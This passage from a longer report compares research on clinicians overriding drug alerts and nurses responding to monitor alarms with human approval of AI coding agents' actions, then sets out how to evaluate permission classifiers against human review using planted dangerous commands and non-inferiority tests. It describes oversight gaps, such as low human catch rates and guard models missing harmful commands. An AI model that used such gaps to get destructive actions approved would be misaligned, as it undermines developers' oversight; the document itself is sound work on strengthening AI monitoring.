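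Wong and colleagues, whose work Poly and colleagues also reviewed, studied six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of the overrides against criteria set in advance and found 82% appropriate. One common case was an allergy alert for paracetamol, usually for a patient whose recorded allergy was to a pill combining paracetamol with a stronger painkiller rather than to paracetamol alone.

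The same hospital provides the best evidence that an override rate depends on the alerts as much as on the clinicians. In 2015 it replaced its own software, which staff had tuned for years, with a commercial system that produced about five times as many alerts. Wong and colleagues had also studied intensive-care patients under the old system.

| Alert about | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Overrides judged appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Overrides judged appropriate |
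|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Interacting drugs | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |
| Older patients | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |

Most of the doctors' overrides of kidney alerts were wrong under the old system and right under the new one, although the override rate alone would suggest that doctors had become more careless. The commercial software had added alerts about minerals such as potassium. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, so doctors were right to dismiss them. The comparison is rough, because the pharmacists judged only selected kinds of alert and just 21 overrides in the last row of the newer study. Still, changes in the alerts are a much more likely explanation than doctors becoming more careless about kidneys while becoming far more careful about older patients.

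In the new system, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 96.8% of dose alerts. The pharmacists judged 88% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 44% of the 41 dose overrides. Like these override rates, the approval rate for agent prompts doesn't show how many of the decisions were appropriate.

Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these led to a possible or definite injury. Inappropriate overrides were riskier, with 16.5 injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. If both rates refer to drugs that patients received, about 43 of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because there were so many more of them. An appropriate override can still lead to injury because the doctor has accepted a risk to give the patient a drug they need.

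#### A catch rate for flagged orders

These studies don't report a catch rate, because the reviewers judged only the overrides and not the alerts that clinicians accepted. But they do allow an upper limit. If every accepted alert deserved to be accepted, then:

highest possible catch rate = share accepted ÷ (share accepted + share wrongly overridden)

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts in primary care after the hospitals had screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate.

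| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged wrong | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, screened alerts (Slight) | 60% | 32% | 68% |
| Outpatients (Nanji) | 53% | about 50% | 64% |
| Inpatients (Nanji) | 73% | 40% | 48% |
| Intensive care (Wong) | 88.5% | 18% | 41% |

Clinicians surely accepted some needless alerts, which would make the true rates lower. The limits are also approximate, because the sampled overrides may not represent the rest. Slight and colleagues, for example, sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even so, trained professionals who had just read a warning seem to have let through at least a third of the orders they should have changed. In Yan's experiment, people approved a similar share, 46%, of the overreaching actions that a model had escalated to them.

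Studies also differ in what they count as a wrong override. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but Poly and colleagues found that the share of appropriate overrides for interacting drugs ranged from 0% to 95% between studies. The spread comes partly from differences in the alerts and partly from the criteria, which each team wrote for itself. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) used a more practical test, which was whether a hospital pharmacist who reviewed the override recommended a change. Doctors had overridden 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of the alerts concerned a single pair of blood thinners, and many false alarms arose because the software looked for interactions over too long a period.

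### Do more alerts mean less attention?

Alert fatigue could work in at least two ways. In the first, a clinician faces too much information to separate the useful alerts from the useless ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls this cognitive overload. In the second, desensitisation, the clinician responds less to an alert the more often it appears. The remedy for overload is to show fewer useless alerts, while the remedy for desensitisation is to make alerts look new, like the security warnings that kept changing their appearance.

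Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders might accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

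The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from the month each appeared, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was about flu vaccination, and the decline was probably due to patients getting the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

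Doctors who accept fewer alerts aren't necessarily paying less attention to them. Each reminder adds work, and a doctor with five reminders and a 15-minute appointment may read them all and act on one. Ignoring repeats is also often sensible. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, presumably because nothing had changed. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were about 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

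A better test would count only inappropriate overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite one study that did this for alerts about drug interactions with the blood thinner warfarin. Inappropriate overrides were associated with only one of the factors it examined, the number of unimportant alerts that appeared at the same time. This is fairly direct evidence that unimportant alerts make people miss important ones, but it comes from one small retrospective study.

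Habit may be weakest when an alert is rare and specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them clear the drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and yearly acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 912 of the other 949 (96%). So clinicians who override most alerts will still follow a warning that gives them new information.

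### Bedside monitors

Monitors that track heart rhythm, breathing and blood pressure raise far more alarms than drug software does. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

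Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that signal a dangerous heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Movement such as brushing teeth could look like a deadly rhythm on most of the sensors at once. One patient, whose heartbeat produced weak signals on some sensors, accounted for 45% of the alarms, so the overall percentage might be different in another month.

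True alarms could be useless too. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient's heart rate hovered around the alarm limit, and because nobody had adjusted the settings, the monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days.

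Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. They do describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed how long each took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded while no staff were in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

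| Unimportant alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time in intensive care | Modelled response time on a general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The times in the table, which seem to show a clear effect of exposure, are estimates from a statistical model, and the observed delays were less regular. In intensive care, the observed median rose from 1.6 minutes to 6.3 and then 16. On the ward, it rose from 9.8 minutes to 11.6 and then fell to 8.3, although the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes in the last group, compared with about 18 in the first. The study was also too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse may have been slow because she was busy, or because she had correctly learned that a particular child's sensor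 was loose.

A larger study by the same group did not find the effect again. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms on one ward, and the researchers could adjust for more of these differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of unimportant alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms, and they were slower when a family member was in the room. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in about half the time others took.

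Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or 0.4%, needed action. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses responded to those 50 in under a minute on average. They had apparently become good at guessing which alarms mattered. The way the researchers classified alarms may explain part of this, since a nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find something that needs treatment. The nurses did tire, responding a little more slowly with each hour of a shift. But the slow average response didn't mean they were neglecting children in danger.

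Ten years of newer devices don't seem to have solved the problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that looked at them, and some hospitals had switched alarms off to spare their nurses.

### A block that worked too well

If clinicians override warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this approach in a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. They chose warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination well established to make serious bleeding much more likely.

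The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two systems. In the control group, clinicians who ordered both drugs got the hospitals' usual warning from a pharmacist. In the other group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, describes the certification as deliberately inconvenient and the design as a "nearly hard stop".

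| | Usual practice | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 194 |
| Clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |

The block had a large effect, but the hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocked group were late getting a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

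Without the block, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders (13.5%), so the block stopped about 85 more. There was one known delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the prescribing figures don't measure. The combination is sometimes the right treatment, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, including some with HIV.

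The trial's main measure also counted every abandoned order as a success, whether or not the patient needed the drug. A permission system that counted every blocked command as a dangerous one would make the same mistake. Strom and colleagues discovered the false blocks only because they also monitored what happened to patients.

When a classifier wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually only has to retry once, so the trial is not an argument against blocking in general. The trial is more relevant to urgent work, such as when a company's payment service is down and a classifier refuses the command that would restart it. Each minute of delay is then expensive, and a quick way to get a justified exception matters as much as it did in the hospitals. The hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, which involves a second person who knows about drugs and can be persuaded.

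### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Hospitals have tried to remove useless alerts by hand. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of interaction alerts before the hospital turned off the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate may have fallen only because the hospital removed alerts that pharmacists always overrode, without any change in how they responded to the rest. Out of 1,000 alerts, they would have accepted 70 at first. If the hospital had then removed 500 that they always overrode, the same 70 acceptances would be 14% of the remaining 500, giving an override rate of 86%.

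Machine learning could find errors that fixed rules miss or identify which alerts to remove. The review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) lists ten studies of such systems. Most of the models predict which prescriptions are wrong or unusual, but two predict how the user will respond to an alert.

Predicting how clinicians will respond to alerts is a risky way to decide which alerts to show, because some of their responses are wrong. Past approvals are a bad guide to which permission prompts to show for the same reason. Suppose a model predicted the overrides in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study perfectly, and the hospital hid every alert that a clinician would have overridden. The acceptance rate would rise from 47% to 100%, and nobody would complain of alert fatigue. But clinicians would write the same prescriptions as before, and those that they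 had been wrong to keep after an alert, about a quarter of the original alerts, would now go through without any warning.

Systems that look for errors have produced better evidence. MedAware, a commercial product, compares each prescription with patterns in past records. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

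The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the new system prompted only about 8% as many changes as the old one, because it raised so few alerts. That would be a loss if the hospital had switched off the old software and the old changes had been worthwhile. But the 2024 review describes MedAware as running on top of the regular system, in which case its changes add to the old ones. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers considered about 80% of a sample clinically valid.

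*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested another system, MedGuard, which checks whether a drug fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000. Doctors accepted 57% of the alerts, well above the usual rate for drug alerts, but the study had no comparison group. Doctors could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription, which may improve the record but doesn't prevent a drug injury.

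So clinicians accept a larger share of the alerts from these systems, but that could be entirely because the alerts are better. None of the results shows that a clinician who sees fewer alerts is more likely to heed a given important one. To find out, researchers would have to show the same important alert to clinicians with and without the filter. The results also cover changes to prescriptions, not whether fewer patients came to harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that machine-learning filters have been feasible at single sites but have not been evaluated more widely, whereas randomised trials have already tested AI in breast screening.

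### What carries over to agent approvals

Drug alerts, like security alerts, appear only after software has found a problem. Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study found about one alert for every 13 orders. This evidence is therefore most relevant to designs such as Copilot's assisted permissions. The upper limits of 41% to 68% suggest that many correct flags in such designs may not stop anything. Manual approval is more like the bedside monitors.

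Nurses responded quickly to the important alarms even though these were extremely rare, which offers some hope for manual approval. But a monitor signals what kind of alarm it is. On the units that Drew and colleagues studied, the most serious alarms beeped continually, while minor ones beeped once or silently displayed a message. A coding agent's approval prompt for a harmless build script can look exactly like the prompt for a malicious one. Making the prompt for an irreversible action look different might help, if the software can identify which actions are irreversible.

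Clinicians often override alerts correctly because they know something the software doesn't, for example, that the patient took the drug last year without trouble. Developers similarly know more than a classifier about what they asked an agent to do, but often not about what a command will do.

Clinicians also have more ways to recover from a wrong decision than people who approve an agent's commands. The most common reason clinicians give for overriding an alert is "will monitor", which is reasonable when harm develops over hours and a nurse can stop the drug. Monitoring wouldn't help with a command that deletes a database in two seconds. In the intensive-care study, a third of the overridden orders never led to the patient receiving the drug, so there was often still time to change course, whereas an agent's command runs as soon as it is approved.

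Doctors and developers also have different incentives. A doctor who overrides an alert shares legal responsibility for the result and may have to record a reason. This could make doctors more careful than a developer working on their own project, but liability also gives hospitals and software suppliers a motive to warn about everything. An AI company that was liable for each bad command might add prompts for the same reason.

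Dangerous cases are also much more common among drug alerts than among permission prompts. Wrong overrides alone made up about 16% of alerts in intensive care and 26% among outpatients. Even by the pharmacists' lenient test, the figure was nearly 3%, or about 28 times the one in 1,000 assumed earlier for permission prompts. People tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare, so a developer who approves commands all day may catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones than doctors do.

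The difference in base rates also limits how far AI companies can copy the best method in this research, which is to have experts review a sample of what people let through. Wong and colleagues reviewed 2,448 overrides and found that about 450 were wrong. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users caught 14% of those, a sample of 2,448 approved commands would contain about two dangerous ones.

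## How should a head-to-head evaluation be designed?

Ordinary approvals include too few dangerous actions to measure a catch rate by sampling them. Evaluators have to create dangerous actions and show them to both the classifier and the human approvers, and the result depends heavily on how they do this. For example, Anthropic's paid testers worked on machines they had no reason to care about, and the model in Yan's experiment could only pass an action to a person. A company can't use either result to predict what would happen if it moved its own developers from one mode to another.

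### Fix the decision first

The evaluators should first write down the decision the evaluation will inform, the actions it covers and the result that would change it. A software company might write, "We will make the classifier the default for ordinary projects if it catches more dangerous actions than our developers do now." A bank where a second engineer already reads every production command would use that engineer as the baseline. Evaluators who don't write down the decision may choose a baseline after seeing the results, when they can almost always find one that the classifier beats.

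The decision also determines the margin, which is the largest drop in catch rate the company would accept in exchange for other benefits. Suppose the margin is five percentage points below careful review. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that means up to five extra misses per 100,000 requests. Reading those requests at 20 seconds each takes about 556 hours, so the company saves at least 111 hours of work per extra miss. If a typical miss does more harm than those 111 hours are worth, a five-point margin is too large.

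### Set up five arms

| Arm | What happens | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval as people do it | Users keep their own allow rules and get no special instructions | For most users, this is what the classifier replaces |
| Careful review | Users know they are looking for danger and have paid time to read | It shows what a company gives up if it already has good reviewers |
| Classifier alone | The classifier's verdict is final | This is the proposed replacement |
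| Classifier with escalation | The classifier sends some actions to a person, who decides | People may approve what the classifier flags |
| No check | Every action runs in a disposable copy of the project | It shows how much harm there was to prevent |

The escalation arm needs a rule for which actions reach the person. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending only those the monitor is unsure about and stating what evidence is missing. Evaluators should count the dangerous actions that the classifier never sent to the person separately from those that the person approved. Better rules or more context might fix the first kind of miss, but only a better prompt or a firmer block would fix the second.

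Nobody should run dangerous actions on a real project to find out what they do. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) demonstrates a safer method in a simulated back office for an online shop. The method restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes a different action, and has the same agent continue from there five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. A supervisor gets credit only for the difference between the two success rates.

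Replaying the original action serves as the no-check arm. Without it, evaluators would credit a check with preventing harm that would never have happened, because the server would have refused the command or the agent would have noticed and repaired the mistake. But the method requires software that behaves identically every time. Canale and Soulis confirm that every earlier output matches byte for byte before they change anything. A project that connects to live services would fail that test, so the evaluators would have to build imitation services.

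Replay also measures false blocks better. Canale and Soulis include runs that would have succeeded without interruption. They penalize the supervisor five points for every interruption, plus any damage it does to the run. A false block that the agent works around in one step therefore carries a much smaller penalty than one that derails the task.

### Choose a design

In the simplest design, both checks judge the same recorded actions, so any difference must come from the checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that comparing the two item by item usually narrows the uncertainty. The weakness is that people are judging somebody else's work and have nothing at stake.

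Evaluators who use recordings should stop each one at the moment of decision, so that neither side benefits from hindsight, which can matter a lot. In Canale and Soulis's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, but it scored 14.5 points lower when it had to step in live on the same runs.

A second design randomly assigns users or sessions to modes and lets people work normally. This captures effects that a recording can't, such as retries, allow rules and longer sessions. Assigning users is usually better than assigning sessions, because someone who spends the morning in auto mode may read prompts differently in the afternoon, and may save risky jobs for the mode they trust. The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they later switch modes. The people who abandon manual approval are probably those most tired of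 prompts, and leaving them out would make the group look more careful than it was. The drawback is that real dangers are rare, so the study may need to be very large.

The third design plants test actions in real work. People see them on their own projects, at their usual pace, and the evaluators know how many dangerous actions they planted. For most companies, the best choice is probably to combine designs by randomly assigning users to modes, planting the same dangerous actions in each group, and having the classifier judge every planted action.

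### Learn from airports and simulated phishing

Airports have used planted tests for decades. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of some real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image.

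In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better on the covert tests, so planted tests do reflect real detection ability. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the projected ones. Earlier research at another airport found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic.

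The planted catch rate is therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real threats people would catch. Rating an individual also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed 93 images per screener in the first six months, and 189 in the last, before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would need more than six weeks of work to see 93 planted prompts. Comparing modes requires only group averages, so a few tests per person are enough.

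The airport data has no false-alarm rate because the machines recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained a bottle of water or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. An evaluation of permission prompts should plant harmless requests as well, or have someone label the real requests that people refuse.

#### Simulated phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. The main lesson of these tests for permission prompts is that the results depend heavily on which email is sent. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The share who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email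 in January and the password email in June would have seen the click rate fall sharply even if employees were no more careful than before.

Ho and colleagues avoided this mistake by randomly assigning employees to training or no training and sending both groups the same emails. The trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. Likewise, each arm of a permission study needs the same planted actions, in the same proportions, early and late in the study.

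The researchers also had technical problems that anyone running a permission study should expect. An email filter quarantined nearly all the messages to one group in each of two months, and Microsoft's software automatically opened some of the links, which looked like employees clicking. With permission prompts, an allow rule could approve a planted command before anyone sees it. That counts as a miss for manual approval as a system, but not as a person misreading a prompt, so the software should log whether the prompt appeared on the screen and whether a person answered it.

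#### Ethical limits

Tests like these can hurt people. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturing company right after they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Those who had clicked felt more stressed than those who had reported it, and less confident about spotting the next one. Most respondents in both groups thought the campaign was worthwhile. The survey reached only about 5% of those who had clicked or reported, and it can't establish that the test caused the whole difference between the groups.

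In an experiment with 793 people, set in imaginary workplaces, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues found that simulated phishing was more acceptable when employees had agreed to it beforehand, and less acceptable when clicking led to an interview or dismissal. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises employers not to run campaigns in secret or use them to catch people out. UC San Diego Health told its staff that simulations would happen, though not when, and that the results would not affect their jobs. The researchers received only anonymous data. A company that tests permission prompts should take the same precautions and ask for consent before the first planted test.

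#### Make planted commands unable to run

Anthropic's method of changing only the text on the tester's screen is a good start. More can go wrong in real work, so the planting software needs a few extra rules.

- The command names only dummy targets, such as a server that doesn't exist or a password that opens nothing, because a user may copy it into their own terminal.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the user answers, then shows the real request. Otherwise someone who spotted the danger might spend the afternoon changing passwords.
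- The planted command stays out of the agent's own record, or the agent will react to it.
- When the classifier blocks a planted command, the block doesn't count towards the three in a row that make auto mode bring the prompts back.

Revealing each test reminds people that dangerous actions can occur and may make them more vigilant than usual. The evaluators should therefore give each person only a few tests and report the results of the first one separately.

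### Match the conditions and report the rest

| Item | What to do | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Plant at the same low rate in every arm | People catch more when danger is common |
| Position in the session | Pick the planted prompt at random and log how many came before it | A fixed time puts the fastest clickers in the "late" group |
| Severity | Report trivial, serious and irreversible harm separately | Many protected scratch files can hide one lost database |
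| Ambiguity | Separate clear dangers from actions that depend on what the user meant | The mix of cases can decide the winner |
| Information | Save exactly what the person and the classifier could see | Missing evidence looks like bad judgement |
| False blocks | Give each dangerous action a harmless twin | A check that blocks everything wins |
| Time | Count reading, waiting, retries and repairs | Careful review looks free |
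| Coverage | Start from every action the agent proposes | Actions that skip the check disappear from the results |

A prompt's position in a session matters even over short periods. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, one study of projected threat images found that airport screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. Airports often rotate screeners about every 20 minutes, but a developer may answer prompts all day.

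The mix of severity and ambiguity in a test set can reverse the result. In an invented example, a test set contains equal numbers of three kinds of dangerous action, but 80% of the dangerous actions in real work are overeager.

| | Careful review catches | Classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant destruction | 88% | 95% |
| Overeager actions | 85% | 75% |
| Hidden effects | 40% | 60% |
| Average in the test set (equal shares) | 71% | 77% |
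| Average in real work (10%, 80%, 10%) | 81% | 76% |

The classifier does better than human approval on the test set but worse in real work, even though its performance on each kind of action is the same. Evaluators should therefore weight the results by the mix of actions in real work, which they can estimate by having experts label a random sample of everything the agent does. The sample must be large. In Jarmak's example, 100 ordinary items include only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

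Wu, Chen and colleagues set a good example for coverage by counting every shell command the agent proposed, including those that Claude Code treats as read-only and never sends to its classifier. They also checked whether each system blocked the command that did the damage. Scoring whole tasks by whether anything was blocked would have ranked one guard model, TS-Guard, near the top, because it blocked something in 87% of their dangerous tasks. However, it blocked the harmful command in only 9%.

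### Seal the test set, label it blind and register the plan

The evaluators should divide their dangerous actions into a practice set, which the classifier's developer may study, and a sealed set that the developer never sees. They should also record the exact version of the classifier, its rules and the agent. The sealed set becomes less useful after the results come out, because developers will tune their products to whatever becomes public. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues replaced at least a tenth of its test images each year, but familiarity with the images may still explain some of the rise in its screeners' scores.

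At least two experts, and preferably three, should label each action before the classifiers or human approvers judge it. Experts who label afterwards can too easily excuse a miss as not really dangerous. The experts can judge the damage, but before revealing any verdict, the evaluators should ask the user who gave the instruction whether they intended the action.

A classifier may also give different answers for the same action. When Yan ran a model ten times on each of ten hard-to-classify tools, it gave inconsistent action labels for five of them. That model was sorting tools by their consequences, not approving actions, but an approval classifier could be inconsistent too, so the evaluation should run it several times on each action and report the average.

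Finally, the evaluators should publish the plan before collecting data, including the main measure, the margin, the exclusions, the number of people and the stopping rule. Yan registered the main comparisons but no margin, so Yan could not claim that approval of every action and automated review were equivalent on the share of required actions completed, even though it was at least 94% with both. The plan should also cover how to assign people recruited late. For example, continuing to randomize among all the groups would have kept Yan's assignment fully random.

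### Work out how many dangerous actions are needed

A small study is enough to compare a classifier with habitual approval. If the true catch rates are close to 83% and 14%, ten or twenty dangerous actions per arm would usually reveal the difference. Comparing the classifier with careful review is much harder, because their catch rates may be close.

Finding no significant difference is not enough. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 dangerous actions and the classifier catches 40. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the classifier could easily be 20 points worse. A non-inferiority test instead asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. The number of dangerous actions needed in each arm is approximately:

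n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + c(1 − c)] ÷ (m − h + c)²

Here h is the true catch rate of careful human review, c is the classifier's, and m is the margin. The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of wrongly passing a classifier that is worse by exactly the margin, and the 0.842 sets an 80% chance of passing one whose true catch rate is c. If both catch 90% and the margin is five percentage points, n is 6.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 445.

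| Careful review catches | Classifier catches | Dangerous actions per arm | Ordinary requests per arm at one danger in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 206 | 206,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 445 | 445,000 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,344 | 1,344,000 |
| 75% | 75% | 927 | 927,000 |

No sample size is large enough to show that a classifier that catches 83% is acceptable when reviewers catch 90%, because it is worse by more than the margin. The last column shows why dangerous requests need to be planted. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would need about 4,450 working days to see 445 natural dangers, and somebody would still have to find them among the 445,000 requests. With one planted danger per 50 requests, 22,250 requests are enough.

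The evaluation needs fewer actions if the classifier and the people judge the same ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, one set of 445 actions is enough for both. If they tend to miss the same actions, so that they disagree on only 10% of all actions, about 247 are enough.

Testing each person several times has the opposite effect, because a careless person's answers resemble each other. If each person sees k planted dangers and the correlation between a person's answers is r, the number of tests required rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With five dangers each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.4, which raises the requirement from 445 tests to 623, or about 125 people. The dangers also have to vary, because showing the same few commands to more people doesn't test the classifier on new cases.

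### Check the laboratory against real work

Radiology researchers have long tested how well people read images, and they have found that laboratory results don't always carry over to the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had originally read in the clinic. They did better in the clinic, and their results varied less between radiologists there.

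A laboratory study can make people look worse than they are. With permission prompts, it could make developers look either worse or better, because they have more to lose at work but also have deadlines and distractions there. Evaluators can measure this bias by using some of the same planted actions in the laboratory and at work.

#### Judge the system by its outcomes

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening went further and judged the whole system by patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial tested something like the escalation arm rather than an AI working alone.

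An earlier report from the trial found that AI support led to 29% more detected cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Doctors find these cancers whichever screening method missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

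| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had set its margin at 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so AI support narrowly passed. The result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference between 82 and 93 cases could be due to chance. But AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, so being no worse was enough to justify the change.

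For coding agents, the equivalent of an interval cancer is harm that surfaces later, such as a lost database, the use of a leaked password or an emergency restore from backup. Investigators who don't know which mode a session used should count these cases. If serious harm occurs in one session in 10,000 and the two modes are equally safe, a 20% margin like MASAI's would require about 3.7 million sessions per arm. If the classifier halves the harm, about 240,000 per arm would be enough. Only a large vendor has that many sessions, and its count would still omit undiscovered leaks.

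### Roll out by lottery and expect the result to expire

A company that has decided to switch can still run a comparison by switching its teams in random order. With 20 teams, it could draw lots and move five every two weeks, each time comparing the teams that have switched with those still waiting. If a new agent model arrives partway through, it affects both groups at once, so it doesn't distort the comparison the way it would distort a simple before-and-after study.

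Anthropic also made auto mode the default in stages, but it chose the order by subscription. Individual and Team plans came first, while Enterprise and API customers stayed on the old default for longer. A difference between the two groups could be due to the mode or to the kind of customer. Randomly assigning start dates within the Team plan would have separated the effect of the mode from that of customer type with little extra effort.

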